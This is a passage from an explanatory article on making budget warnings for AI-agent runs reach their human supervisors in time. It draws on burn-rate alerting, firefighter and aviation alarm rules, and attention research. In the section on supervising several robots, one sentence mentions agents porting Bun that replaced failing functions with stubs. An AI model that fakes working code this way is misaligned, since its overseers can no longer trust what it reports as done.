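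Whichever trigger is used, a delay in measuring spending delays the warning. Snowflake, a data company that also sells AI agents, lets customers attach an alert to 80% of an agent's monthly budget. According to Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents*, the system can take up to eight hours to act after spending exceeds a budget, or up to two hours with a faster option. With the same delays, the Friday run's 80% alert could arrive as late as 17:36, more than five hours after the money ran out. The faster option would deliver it by 11:36, with 24 minutes left.

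Snowflake recommends the 80% alert to gain time before an automatic action at 100%. That is reasonable for steady use, because the last fifth of a monthly budget lasts about six days. Snowflake can also trigger an alert on projected spending, which should help with a gradual overrun. However, a projection can't include a loop whose usage isn't in the data yet.

### Why firefighters' alarms now go off earlier

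Firefighters have had the same trouble with a percentage threshold. Their compressed-air breathing sets have a low-air alarm. For decades, US regulations required it to sound with 20% to 25% of the rated service time left, which is 6 to 7.5 minutes on a 30-minute set at the rated consumption.

In 2003, a firefighters' union representative in Columbus, Ohio, petitioned for an earlier low-air alarm on breathing apparatus. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained the problem in a proposed rule, *Open-Circuit Self-Contained Breathing Apparatus Remaining Service-Life Indicator Performance Requirements* (2012). Between 1977 and 2002, the number of structure fires fell by more than half, but the rate of traumatic firefighter deaths rose. Smoke inhalation or asphyxiation caused over 63% of those deaths. Many of the victims had gone deep into a large building, become lost or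 trapped, and run out of air.

A training standard told firefighters to leave before their low-air alarm sounded, but many waited for it. Fire departments found that the 20% to 25% of the air left at that point wasn't enough to get out of a large building. They couldn't set the alarm to sound earlier because the old rule's upper limit was 25%. Fire Engineering's *Expanding time to exit for firefighters* called this the rule's flaw.

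The final rule, HHS's *Self-Contained Breathing Apparatus Remaining Service-Life Indicator Performance Requirements* (2013), made 25% the minimum and allowed manufacturers to offer earlier alarms. FireRescue1 reported that the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes standards for firefighting equipment, required the alarm at 33% in the 2013 edition of its standard. A 30-minute set now gives about ten minutes of warning.

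HHS had considered 33% for everyone but rejected it because people in other jobs used the 25% setting without trouble. One commenter explained that a single percentage doesn't suit all equipment. A closed-circuit set recycles exhaled air and can last four hours, so a continuous alarm starting at 25% would sound for an hour. HHS exempted these sets from the continuous alarm.

Some opponents of the change preferred better training in managing air. HHS based its argument for an earlier alarm on how firefighters died, not on a trial that compared settings, so it doesn't show how many lives the extra minutes save. It is still a strong argument for setting the alarm according to the time firefighters need to get out.

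The NFPA has since also corrected how the alarm measures the remaining air. According to 3M (2025), which makes breathing sets, the newest standard bases the alarm on the volume of air, with a correction for how air behaves at high pressure. *NFPA 1970 (2024) ed. Summary*, from the equipment distributor First Out Rescue Equipment, shows that when 35% of the air is left, the gauge reads 33% of full pressure in a 3,000 psi cylinder and 29% in a 5,500 psi one.

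### Thresholds that start from time

Fuel depots set their tank alarms based on response time. According to PROCESS Worldwide's *Reducing the risk of overfills*, the American Petroleum Institute's overfill prevention standard, API 2350, specifies the time needed to detect a high level, raise an alarm and stop filling. The alarm has to be low enough that the liquid takes at least that long to rise from the alarm level to the overflow point.

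The company can calculate the response time for each tank or use a default. Inspenet, a trade publication, lists defaults of 60, 45, 30 and 15 minutes for tank categories 0 to 3. At 30 minutes, the alarm needs to be half a metre below the critical level if the tank's level rises by one metre an hour, and two metres below if it rises by four metres an hour. Similarly, with a time trigger on a budget, the amount of money left at the warning depends on how fast it is being spent.

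Buncefield, a British oil depot where a tank overflowed and exploded in 2005, shows how much a warning threshold depends on the meter. Akintoye and Harrow describe how a level sensor failed, so the high-level alarm never reached the operator. An independent switch that should have shut off the flow also failed. No alarm setting could have helped while the sensor was giving a false level.

Aviation applies the same principle to fuel. Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, which contains the international standards for operating aircraft, requires jets to carry a final reserve of enough fuel for 30 minutes at holding speed, 1,500 feet above the airport. The reserve for piston-engine aeroplanes is 45 minutes. Airlines convert these times into a weight of fuel for each type of aircraft.

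The final reserve corresponds to the margin *m*, since pilots plan to land with all of it still in the tanks. They therefore have to track the fuel they expect to have on landing as well as the fuel they have now. A jet with three hours of fuel and 2 hours 45 minutes left to fly already has a problem, because it will land with 15 minutes' worth, which is less than the final reserve. A supervisor could likewise compare a run's expected balance at completion with a reserve. However, nobody can estimate how much work an agent has left as reliably as a pilot knows the distance to the airport.

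### Google's burn-rate method

The best-documented burn-rate triggers come from software operations, where the budget is the number of failures a service is allowed. For example, a service with a service level objective (SLO) of answering 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days has an error budget of 0.1%. At a burn rate of 1, it uses up that budget in exactly 30 days. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its *Site Reliability Workbook*, explains how to warn engineers before the budget is gone.

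At burn rate *b*, the share of the budget used in a period *w* is

*b* × *w* / 30 days

A 30-day budget covers 720 hours, so spending at 14.4 times the planned rate uses 14.4/720, or 2%, of the budget each hour. A full budget would last 50 hours at that rate, so an engineer alerted after the first hour has 49 hours before it runs out.

Google's example code uses four combinations. All of them except the 24-hour one are also its recommended starting point:

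| Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget used | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | Page |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Page |
| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | Ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | Ticket |

A page interrupts the engineer immediately, while a ticket can wait until the next working day. Google sets alerts at several burn rates because a single one can miss a service that is using its budget too fast. If the only alert requires a burn rate of 36, a service with a burn rate of 35 never triggers it but uses its whole monthly budget in 20.5 hours.

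The alert goes off only if the average rate is above the limit in both the long window and the short one, which is a twelfth as long. The long window prevents pages for brief spikes, and the short window makes the alert stop soon after the problem does. In Google's example of a ten-minute fault, the one-hour average stays above the limit for an hour after the fault ends, while the five-minute average is back to normal within five minutes.

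The second window would help on the Friday run too. If the supervisor repaired the loop at 04:00, the one-hour average would stay above $75 until 04:20. Adding a five-minute window would stop the alert before 04:02. The five-minute window would be a poor trigger by itself because a single $7 call would push spending above three times the planned rate.

Google advises against the simpler method of alerting people only after the rate has stayed high for a set time. If that time is an hour, a complete outage uses 140% of the monthly budget before the alert goes off. An intermittent problem may never trigger the alert, because every pause resets the timer. An agent that alternates between short waits and retries that use its budget quickly could fail to trigger such an alert for the same reason.

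The method carries over to agents, but the supervisor has to work out new limits from the length of the run and the time needed to respond. On a 48-hour run, spending at 14.4 times the planned rate uses 30% of the budget in one hour, instead of 2%, and all of it in 3 hours 20 minutes. Keeping the 2% limit doesn't work either, because a run that is on plan uses that much in 58 minutes.

Google also warns that burn rates become erratic when a service has few requests. At ten requests an hour, a single failure produces an hourly error rate of 10%, which is a burn rate of 100 when the success target is 99.9%. An agent that makes a few calls that each use a lot of its budget poses a similar problem, so its burn rate needs to be measured over a longer window.

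### Slowing the run to gain time

Sometimes no threshold is early enough. Google gives the example of a service with a monthly availability target of 99.999%, for which a complete outage uses the whole budget in 26 seconds. Many monitoring systems take longer than that to collect the data. Google's solution is to limit how fast a fault can use the budget. If engineers first release a risky change to 1% of users, a fault that affects all of those users takes 43 minutes to use up the budget.

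The equivalent for an agent is a cap on its burn rate. If software limits how much a run can spend per hour, the remaining balance divided by that limit is the minimum lead time, provided the meter is accurate and up to date. A $100-an-hour cap on the Friday run, with a warning once the run has spent 25% of its budget, guarantees nine hours. If the warning came at 80%, the cap would have to be about $27 an hour to guarantee the same nine hours, which is barely above the planned rate.

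Fastly, which relays traffic to AI providers, combines the two in its tutorial *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control*. The tutorial's example warns at $300 per engineer per month, blocks further requests at $400 and limits each engineer to 500 requests a minute. If spending is spread evenly over the month, the $100 between the warning and the block lasts more than a week, but at $100 an hour it lasts only an hour.

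Fastly's example limit of 500 requests a minute is too high to guarantee that hour. If the runaway accounting agent's loop took most of an hour, it made roughly 250 calls a minute and could have stayed within the limit the whole time. At that agent's cost per call, the limit would allow about $100,000 of spending an hour. Fastly also offers token limits, which it suggests for work where a few requests can consume a lot. These would track the cost more closely.

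## Why a single visual warning is often missed

An early threshold gives the supervisor time to respond, but only if they notice the warning. The simplest warning is a banner on the dashboard where the supervisor checks on their agents. Suppose a red banner appears there at 03:00 on Saturday, when the Friday run has enough money left for nine more hours.

The banner can fail in four ways. The supervisor may be away from the screen or looking at another window. They may look at the banner without taking in what it means, or read it, decide to deal with it later and forget. A brighter banner might catch the eye of someone working in another window, but it won't help someone who is away or has already read it.

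### Looking, registering and responding

Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, used an eye tracker to tell some of these failures apart. They had 26 postgraduate students watch a recorded air traffic display for 50 minutes and count the aircraft. Meanwhile, text warnings appeared one at a time in a fixed part of the screen. Each warning lasted ten seconds, and the students had to record its type. Each student got 189 warnings, for a total of 4,914 across the group.

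| What happened | Warnings | Share of all warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Student never looked at the warning | 328 | 6.7% |
| Student looked but recorded nothing | 109 | 2.2% |
| Student looked but recorded the wrong type | 95 | 1.9% |

In three out of four cases where a student recorded nothing, they had never looked at the warning. A warning's position therefore matters at least as much as how clearly it is worded.

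These miss rates are probably too low for a budget warning. The students had practised on the warnings, had passed a test on them and saw a new one every 16 seconds on average, whereas a supervisor might see a budget warning once a month. But the students had only ten seconds to respond, which would have made them miss more.

Li and colleagues treat the 109 warnings in the second row as cases where the student looked without becoming aware of the warning. Some students may instead have read the warning, gone back to counting aircraft and run out of time. Eye-tracking data can't distinguish between these cases. Mumaw and Billman likewise note in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that pilots can look at an indication without being aware of it, and can be aware of information they haven't looked at directly. A dashboard's record that someone opened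 the page is weaker evidence of awareness, because it doesn't show where they looked.

Control-room operators also sometimes see a piece of information and then forget both it and what they had planned to do about it, according to *Attention Support with Soft Visual Cues in Control Room Environments* by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson. Or they may deliberately leave a less urgent item for later, which software can't detect. The paper proposes a gentle reminder that operators notice only when they next look at that part of the screen. The 11 operators who saw mock-ups, six of them air traffic controllers, preferred a change in a symbol's shape or size to a change in colour or opacity. The study collected opinions and didn't measure whether the reminders worked.

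A banner that disappears once the supervisor opens it leaves no reminder. Keeping it on screen until the budget problem is over would at least give a forgetful supervisor another chance to respond.

### How people overlook what is in plain view

Change blindness is the failure to notice that something in a scene has changed. A change normally produces a brief flicker or movement that attracts attention. If someone is looking elsewhere at that moment, or many other things are moving, they miss the flicker and can only find the change by comparing the scene with their memory of it. People are bad at this comparison, particularly when they have other work to do.

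In *Pip and Pop*, Chamberland, Hodgetts and colleagues measured how often people notice visual changes in a simulation of naval air defence. Thirty-two students watched a radar screen, judged how threatening each aircraft was and fired missiles at hostile ones. In each four-minute scenario, eight aircraft unexpectedly became hostile and visibly changed speed or direction. Students had ten seconds to reclassify each one. They caught 81% of the changes using the display alone, and 88% when a sound accompanied each change.

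Of the changes that students failed to catch in either condition, 92% involved aircraft they hadn't reclassified at all, and 8% involved aircraft they had put in the wrong category. The students knew the rules for spotting a hostile aircraft, so most failures came from not noticing the change or not getting to it in time.

Inattentional blindness is the failure to see an object because attention is on something else. It can happen even when the object is brightly coloured or moving, and it doesn't require a change in the scene. Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014), in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, review evidence that it is more likely when the task is demanding, the person has a lot to remember or the object is unexpected. A supervisor debugging one agent's code meets all three conditions when a banner about another agent appears.

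Under pressure, people may also concentrate on one part of their work and neglect the rest, which psychologists call attentional narrowing or tunnelling. They take in information from a smaller area of the screen, so a warning near the edge is harder to notice. This is a particular problem for budget warnings, because the supervisor may be busy repairing the same fault that is using up the money.

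### The NSEEV model of noticing

The NSEEV model combines these effects into a prediction of whether someone will notice an event. The letters stand for noticing, salience, effort, expectancy and value. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, describe how it works. A simulated eye moves around a layout of displays and looks more often at areas with a higher score. The four parts of the score add up, each with its own weight *w*:

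*A* = *w*₁*S* − *w*₂*F* + *w*₃*X* + *w*₄*V*

*S* is salience, or how much the area stands out from its background. *F* is the effort of moving the eyes there from their current position. *X* is expectancy, which depends on how often something new appears in the area. *V* is value, the importance of a task multiplied by how relevant the area is to it.

A made-up example shows why a bright banner can lose. Suppose all the weights are 1 and each quantity runs from 0 to 1:

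| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document the supervisor is editing | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Banner on a second monitor | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Same banner beside the document | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The banner on the second monitor is three times as conspicuous as the document and twice as valuable. It still scores lower because it is further away and nothing ever happens there. Making it as conspicuous as possible would raise its score only to 1.4, but moving it beside the document would raise it to 1.8.

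Expectancy is difficult for a designer to change, because people don't expect a warning that seldom appears. In *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, Steelman, McCarley and Wickens criticise design standards for emphasising salience, which alone doesn't guarantee that an alert captures attention. *Great expectations* reports an experiment in which people did a tracking task while watching for alerts around it. They missed more alerts in places where alerts were unlikely to appear, and clutter and distance from the gaze impaired detection more in those places. A budget warning should therefore appear where the supervisor already expects news about the run, such as its progress line.

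The model also helps to explain a collision at Tokyo's Haneda Airport on 2 January 2024, when a landing airliner hit a coast guard plane that had been standing on the runway for about 40 seconds. Five of the six people on the coast guard plane died. The airport had a system to warn controllers of this situation, and Airways reports that it displayed a warning but the controllers didn't notice it. According to AVweb's *Human Error Blamed For Fatal Haneda Airport Collision*, a series of distractions also kept a controller from noticing the coast guard plane itself.

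The system warned controllers by changing the colours of the runway and aircraft labels on their screens. According to FlightGlobal, controllers "did not normally expect to take any action" even when the system displayed a warning. In the model's terms, a warning that calls for no action has little value. A more conspicuous colour might have helped, but the controllers would still have needed a reason to look for it.

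### What pilots miss in simulators

The best evidence on rare events comes from cockpits. Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 studies in which pilots in realistic simulators encountered something unexpected, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light on the instrument panel. On average, pilots failed to notice 32% of these events. The rate depended on where the event was and on whether it was the first surprise of the experiment:

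| Location of the event | First or only surprise | Later surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| On the cockpit instruments | 41% | 41% |

After one surprise, pilots were much better at noticing the next if it appeared outside the window, as the model would predict. They didn't improve at noticing events on the instruments, where a warning light would be. This surprised Wickens and colleagues, who suspected that the studies behind the two figures differed in other ways. The pooled data can't settle that, because the studies used different equipment and tasks.

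Attention-grabbing displays made pilots more likely to miss unexpected events. Pilots whose instrument panel showed a "highway in the sky", a three-dimensional picture of the route, missed the first surprise outside the window 55% of the time, compared with 33% for pilots without the display. A dashboard full of moving charts could similarly cause supervisors to miss a banner next to it.

A third of events is a lot for trained pilots to miss, but they might have noticed some of them eventually if the simulator experiment had gone on longer. Wickens and colleagues had wanted to include real accidents, and found that in nearly all the relevant reports the pilots eventually noticed the problem.

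They then checked the model against six of the pooled miss rates. Its predictions correlated with the observed rates at 0.73, and each was within 14 percentage points, but six rates allow only a rough test. The model counts an event as missed if the simulated eye doesn't reach it within 7.5 seconds. The researchers had no firm basis for this limit and chose it because it fitted earlier data best. They also used the model to predict how often a lone pilot watching a traffic display would miss a surprising event outside the window. It predicted a miss rate of 52%, rising to 83% if the pilot was also dealing with an engine failure, but nobody had tested these predictions on pilots.

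Some of the earlier data came from research on the flight mode annunciator, a small cockpit panel that shows which automatic mode is controlling the aircraft. Like an agent's status label, it can change without any action by the person monitoring it. Wickens and colleagues mention an airliner that crashed in the Everglades after its crew failed to notice that the autopilot had disengaged and then missed an altitude alert.

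Wickens, Sebok and Bzostek report that the model's predictions of where pilots look in a Boeing 747 simulator had a correlation of 0.85 with where they actually looked. In a simpler experiment on noticing mode changes, the correlation was above 0.95. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers adjusted the model's settings to fit that experiment. But the experiment varied clutter, layout and salience, so it supports the claim that all three affect whether someone notices a small change of status. A supervisor can easily overlook an agent's label switching from "running" to "retrying" for the same reasons.

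### Five warnings on an air traffic screen

Imbert and colleagues compared five designs for visual warnings, including two that French air traffic controllers had used since 1999. The 30 participants worked at the French civil aviation research centre. Most were engineers, and five were controllers. Each guided an aircraft along a route on a large screen and entered orders for it, while notifications appeared on other aircraft at least 18.75 centimetres away. Participants had to click on the aircraft with the notification before it disappeared, after about 20 seconds on average.

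Everyone received eight notifications of each design in random order, so each design appeared 240 times:

| Design | What it looked like | Missed | Harmed the main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Orange-red text | 20 (8.3%) | No |
| Colour-Blink | Coloured text that blinked | 21 (8.8%) | No |
| Box-Animation | Coloured text with four pulsing yellow chevrons around it | 0 | No |
| Halo | Circles closing in on the aircraft | 0 | Yes |
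| Shadow-Mask | The rest of the screen darkened and the aircraft vibrated | 0 | Yes |

Blinking made no difference to the miss rate, even though controllers' screens used blinking text for the most urgent alerts, which warn of a possible collision. People also took more than twice as long to respond to the two text designs as to the others, a difference of about three seconds.

The three designs with larger movements had no misses in 240 notifications each. The true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or somewhat higher because the same 30 people provided all the data. A purely visual warning can therefore work very well for someone who is looking at the screen.

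But Halo and Shadow-Mask disrupted the main task. Participants made more mistakes guiding their aircraft, and some complained that Shadow-Mask forced them to drop work that might be more important than the alert. Imbert and colleagues would reserve both designs for extreme emergencies. They preferred Box-Animation, which people noticed slightly later but which let them choose when to switch tasks. They suggest that Box-Animation worked better than blinking text because its chevrons moved over a larger area and more jerkily, and because people see yellow better than red at the edge of their vision.

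The French standard that Imbert and colleagues used sets 30 degrees from the centre of gaze as the limit for seeing red and green correctly. At a viewing distance of 70 centimetres, that is about 40 centimetres from the point where the supervisor is looking. A red badge on a second monitor can easily be further away, so the supervisor may not see that it is red until they turn towards it.

The miss rates could be higher in ordinary work. The experimenters told participants to prioritize notifications over guiding the aircraft, and one arrived about every 30 seconds. A supervisor who gets a single warning on a busy afternoon hasn't been told to prioritize it and isn't expecting it. Showing the text designs for longer might not have reduced the misses, because people had responded to 95% of all notifications within 6.4 seconds and most of the remaining time added few responses.

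### Passive and blocking warnings

Software can require people to respond to a warning before they continue, so it doesn't have to rely on catching their eye. For suspicious sites, web browsers sometimes use a passive warning, such as an icon in the address bar, which leaves the page usable. They also use blocking warnings, which replace the page until the person chooses to leave or go on.

A banner is passive. A blocking window would instead cover the supervisor's dashboard until they chose to add money, stop the run or postpone the decision. Someone working on the dashboard couldn't overlook the window, but they could close it without reading it, and it would interrupt whatever they were doing. Shadow-Mask, the closest of Imbert's designs, darkened the screen without stopping people from working and still made them worse at their main task. A blocking window therefore seems better suited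 to the last moment when a decision is still useful than to an early notice with nine hours left.

If the window blocks only the dashboard, it is no more likely than a banner to interrupt a supervisor who is writing in another program.

### People who supervise several robots

Supervising several robots resembles supervising AI agents more than flying an aircraft does. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), novices watched three or six simulated robots follow planned paths on a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to drift off its path. After six seconds it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant had already steered it back. In half the trials, a warning icon appeared next to the drifting robot's name in a list beside the map.

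The analysis covers 21 people, most of them students, who each completed all four combinations (three or six robots, with or without icons) for two and a half minutes. With six robots, the median number that stopped completely was two without icons and zero with them. The icons also made people about two seconds faster at correcting a drifting robot. With three robots, the icons made people about one second faster, and the number of robots that stopped didn't clearly differ.

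An ordinary visual warning can thus help, especially when there is too much to watch. But more than half of the participants said that when icons were available, they used the map mainly to steer robots back and no longer to monitor them. Bahodi and colleagues worry that people who watch only for alerts lose their overview of the situation. In a case like the Bun port, where agents replaced failing functions with stubs, a supervisor who had come to rely on the budget banner would see nothing wrong.

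Two participants also said that they were more willing to let robots correct themselves when there were many of them. They may have noticed a problem and chosen to wait, which is reasonable if robots often recover. The study measured response times but not eye movements, so it can't distinguish slow responses due to waiting from those due to not noticing. An agent's supervisor faces the same choice, since a retry loop sometimes ends without help and sometimes uses up the whole budget.

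### A banner that stays on the screen

The miss rates in these experiments don't carry over directly to supervising a language-model agent, which none of the participants did. They sat at a screen and had seconds to respond, whereas a dashboard banner can stay up for hours, and the supervisor can be away for just as long.

A banner that stays on the screen has a large advantage over a pop-up that vanishes after ten seconds, if someone is there to see it. Wickens and colleagues assume two glances a second, which makes 15 glances in 7.5 seconds. If each glance independently had a 1% chance of landing on the banner, a person would miss it 86% of the time. Over five minutes, they would make 600 glances and miss it only 0.2% of the time. Real glances aren't independent, because a person absorbed in one window may ignore another monitor for an hour, but the advantage is still large.

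If a banner appears while the supervisor is away, they miss the flicker that might have caught their eye. When they return, the banner is just another part of the page, and they have to remember that it wasn't there before to notice it, which is how change blindness occurs. Software could avoid this by replaying the animation when the supervisor returns, for example when the mouse first moves.

Supervisors could also be shown a list of everything that has changed since their last visit, like the one researchers built for naval radar operators. Chamberland and colleagues cite evidence that when operators had several other tasks, the extra information could increase their workload and make them worse at their main job. A list that mixes the budget warning with 200 routine events from the night would probably have the same weakness, so the warning should appear separately.

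A banner, however well designed, can't help until the supervisor looks at the screen. If they open the dashboard at 09:00 on Saturday, the Friday run still has enough money for three more hours. If they open it after lunch, the money has already run out. The nine-hour threshold left eight hours for noticing the warning, so a banner alone is enough only if somebody checks the dashboard at least every eight hours, including at weekends, and notices the banner each time. A supervisor who can't commit to that needs a warning that reaches them away from the screen, such as a ringing or vibrating phone.

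## Combining sight, sound and touch in one warning

A warning that combines sound and text can interrupt a supervisor and then explain why. A ringing phone can reach someone who is looking at something else, but the ring doesn't explain the problem. Text can give the remaining budget and the reason for the warning, and it can stay on the screen after the ringing stops, for as long as the problem lasts.

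Text is also easier to put off because it persists. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes an experiment by Latorella in which people took longer to start an interrupting task if they received it visually. Sarter attributes the delay to people knowing that they can wait because the information will still be there.

### Aviation's two-senses rule

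The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires large aeroplanes to alert the crew through more than one sense when they need to know about a problem immediately. Its regulation, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), defines three levels of alert, each of which has a rough equivalent among the budget warnings:

| Level | Crew awareness | Crew response | Senses | Similar budget warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
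| Warning | Immediate | Immediate | At least two | A $1,000-an-hour loop with 55 minutes left |
| Caution | Immediate | Later | At least two | A $100-an-hour loop with nine hours left |
| Advisory | Needed, but not immediately | Possibly later | One is enough | A run on plan with nine hours left |

The aircraft maker Cessna agreed that warnings should alert two senses but didn't want the rule to apply to every caution. In *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), which explains the final rule, the FAA answered that warnings and cautions both call for immediate awareness and that alerting a second sense helps ensure it. An advisory committee and US accident investigators supported the requirement. The FAA gave no rates of missed alerts in its answer, so the rule reflects expert judgement more than measurement.

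The FAA also publishes guidance for manufacturers under the same title, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010). A typical warning in the guidance has a light in front of each pilot, a text message that identifies the fault, and a tone or voice. The light and sound attract attention, and the message helps the crew find the right procedure. One of the FAA's reasons for using a voice is that it works wherever the pilots are looking.

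The crew can usually silence the sound without removing the message, and the message should disappear when the fault clears. A budget warning could work the same way, with one tap stopping the sound but leaving the text.

### Vibration on a pilot's wrist

Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested touch signals on instructor pilots flying a desktop simulator of a modern airliner. The pilots had to notice when the automation changed mode without a command from them. One group had the standard visual display, another had a vibrating device on the wrist, and a third had both.

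According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots*, the group with only the visual display noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. Vibration also cut the response time from about five seconds to two in one case, and by about one second for most other changes.

The group with vibration alone did about as well as the group with both, so the gain came from touch and not from the number of senses. Sarter reports that the advantage was largest when the pilots were busiest, and that the vibrations didn't make them worse at flying or at spotting other traffic. The device also distinguished two kinds of change by vibrating on the inner or outer wrist, and pilots confused them in only seven of 168 cases.

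In a companion study, Nikolic and Sarter used only visual cues but made them larger, for example by adding a strip of light across the bottom of the monitors. Pilots noticed more changes than with the standard display but still missed a considerable number when they were busy. In a follow-up experiment, such cues attracted less attention against a moving background of similar colour.

Pilots sometimes didn't notice the vibration when they were using the arm with the device on it, for example to move the controls. The device touched their skin, so the results apply better to a smartwatch than to a phone in a bag.

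These were small studies from one laboratory, but a meta-analysis of 43 studies by Burke and colleagues (2006) supports their main finding. *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators* (Donmez, Graham and Cummings, 2008) summarises its results. Adding sound or touch to a visual signal improved performance overall. Sound helped most when people had a single task and a moderate workload, and touch helped most when they had several tasks and a heavy workload. A supervisor who is repairing one agent while others run is closer to the second case.

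### Six alarms under four workloads

In *Optimizing Multimodal Alarm Design for Attention Allocation in Discrete Monitoring Tasks*, Cun, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared six types of alarm that used flashes, sound or vibration, alone or in combination. Twenty-two people carried out routine steps in a simulated take-off. Once per trial, an alarm went off for eight seconds, and they had to press the right key before it ended.

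The alarm came at one of four moments: during a pause, three seconds after an easy step, three seconds after a harder one, or at the same time as the harder one. Everyone met each alarm type once at each moment, so every cell in this table of missed alarms is out of 22:

| Alarm | Pause | After an easy step | After a harder step | During a harder step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
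| Sound | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Visual and sound | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visual and vibration | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sound and vibration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the easy step, 16 of the 22 participants missed the visual alarm, and nobody missed any of the others. The differences at the other three moments were small enough to be due to chance. Across all four moments, participants missed 18 of 88 visual alarms but no more than two of 88 for any other type.

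Cun and colleagues suggest that people relaxed after finishing the easy step, whereas the harder one kept them alert. They may also have been watching the altitude figure, which they needed for the next step. The study didn't track their eyes, so it can't separate these explanations. A visual warning that works well at one moment can fail badly at another, even for the same person at the same screen. Adding sound or vibration helped prevent such failures.

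People who noticed an alarm didn't always respond correctly. When the alarm combined sight, sound and touch, nobody missed it during the pause, but three people pressed the wrong key. Those errors could also be due to chance. The study probably understates how often people would miss a budget warning, because each trial lasted less than three minutes and participants knew it would include an alarm.

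### Supervising drones by sound and touch

In *Assessing the Impact of Auditory Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, Graham and Cummings (2007) had 44 military personnel supervise simulated drones and analysed data from 39 of the participants. Each person flew one mission with a single drone and another with four. They had to correct drones that drifted off course or were going to reach a target late, while listening to radio chatter for a code word.

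Everyone had the same visual display. Some groups heard a single beep when a problem began, while others heard a continuous sound that changed as the problem got worse. People corrected course deviations faster with the continuous sound, possibly because it made them check the map sooner.

The continuous sound also seems to have drowned out other alerts. People were slowest to deal with late arrivals when a continuous sound tracked the drones' course and only a beep signalled a late arrival. The beep lasted about 18 milliseconds and never repeated. In a survey afterwards, 16 participants asked for more than a simple beep, such as a sound that lasted until they dealt with the problem.

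Nobody missed a late arrival completely, even in that group, probably because the display also changed colour. Participants missed nine of the 156 course deviations that Graham and Cummings counted, or 5.8%. Deviations were harder to see because a drone that had only just left its path looked much like one still on it. All four groups had some kind of sound, so the study can't show how much adding sound improves a silent display.

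Donmez and colleagues repeated the four-drone task with touch warnings. A wristband vibrated for course deviations and an inflatable vest squeezed the wearer for late arrivals. The 12 people in the analysis missed one of 92 course deviations and no late arrivals. They corrected the course about 2.5 seconds faster with continuous vibration than with a single burst. They responded to late arrivals about 1.7 seconds faster when the vest squeezed for two seconds than when it squeezed until they responded. This study had no condition without vibration either, and most participants belonged to the laboratory that ran it.

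Monitoring a budget involves both kinds of event. The burn rate changes gradually, like a drone's course, while usage crosses a threshold at one moment, like a late arrival. Neither study lasted more than a few hours, so their apparent support for a continuous burn-rate signal may not extend to longer runs. Many of Graham and Cummings's participants objected to the idea of hearing constant noise day after day, and Donmez and colleagues' participants disliked the constant buzzing even though it made them faster. For a run that lasts all weekend, a signal that stays silent until something goes wrong is more practical.

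### When another sense doesn't help

People can fail to hear an alarm just as they can fail to see one. Psychologists call this inattentional deafness, by analogy with inattentional blindness. Dehais and colleagues (2014) found that pilots sometimes failed to notice a critical alarm sound, and Cun and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a high workload can make people miss both visual and auditory alarms. A supervisor absorbed in a difficult bug may therefore miss both the banner and the chime.

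A sound can also arrive while the supervisor is already listening to something else. In Latorella's experiment, people were slower to acknowledge an interruption when their current task involved listening than when it involved looking. They also started the interrupting task later if it came through a different sense from the one they were using. Such a delay matters much less when the budget will last for hours.

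Some comparisons find no advantage for sound over visual warnings. In *Responses to and Recognition of Simultaneously-Occurring Driving Hazards* (McAlphin, Gutzwiller and Seymour, 2025), students in a driving simulator faced two hazards at once, such as a pedestrian on the left and a car on the right. One group heard three tones and the other saw a flashing red circle. The groups didn't clearly differ in how fast they braked or how many hazards they reported afterwards. With 27 people in the analysis, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

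In both groups, drivers usually noticed the more obvious hazard and often missed the other. Neither alert indicated where to look. If two runs develop problems at the same time, a general alarm sound could likewise lead a supervisor to fix the first one they find and overlook the second.

The study that most resembles supervising an agent gives mixed results. *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Ezeagba, 2025) tested warnings on people who were searching the internet on one screen while a second screen showed a simulated crop sprayer working by itself. Among warnings that used only one sense, visual ones worked best for understanding the problem and judging its urgency, and vibration worked worst. When warnings combined two senses, people were faster with sight and touch than with sight and sound in a quiet setting, but there was no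 clear difference with tractor noise. In a later comparison, people without farming experience were faster with sight and sound.

The poor result for vibration is consistent with the cockpit study, because vibration is good for getting someone's attention but poor for describing a fault. The pilots had to notice a change and tell two vibrations apart, while Ezeagba's participants had to work out what was wrong with a machine.

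The reason to add sound to a visual warning is to reach a supervisor who would otherwise not notice it. Someone already watching the screen responds only slightly faster. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Response Efficiency Under Varying Audiovisual Display Modalities of Flight Deck Warnings*, found that adding a voice shortened pilots' average response from 1.53 to 1.42 seconds for steady messages and from 1.65 to 1.43 seconds for flashing ones. Savings that small don't matter to a supervisor who has nine hours to respond.

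### Matching the sound to the urgency

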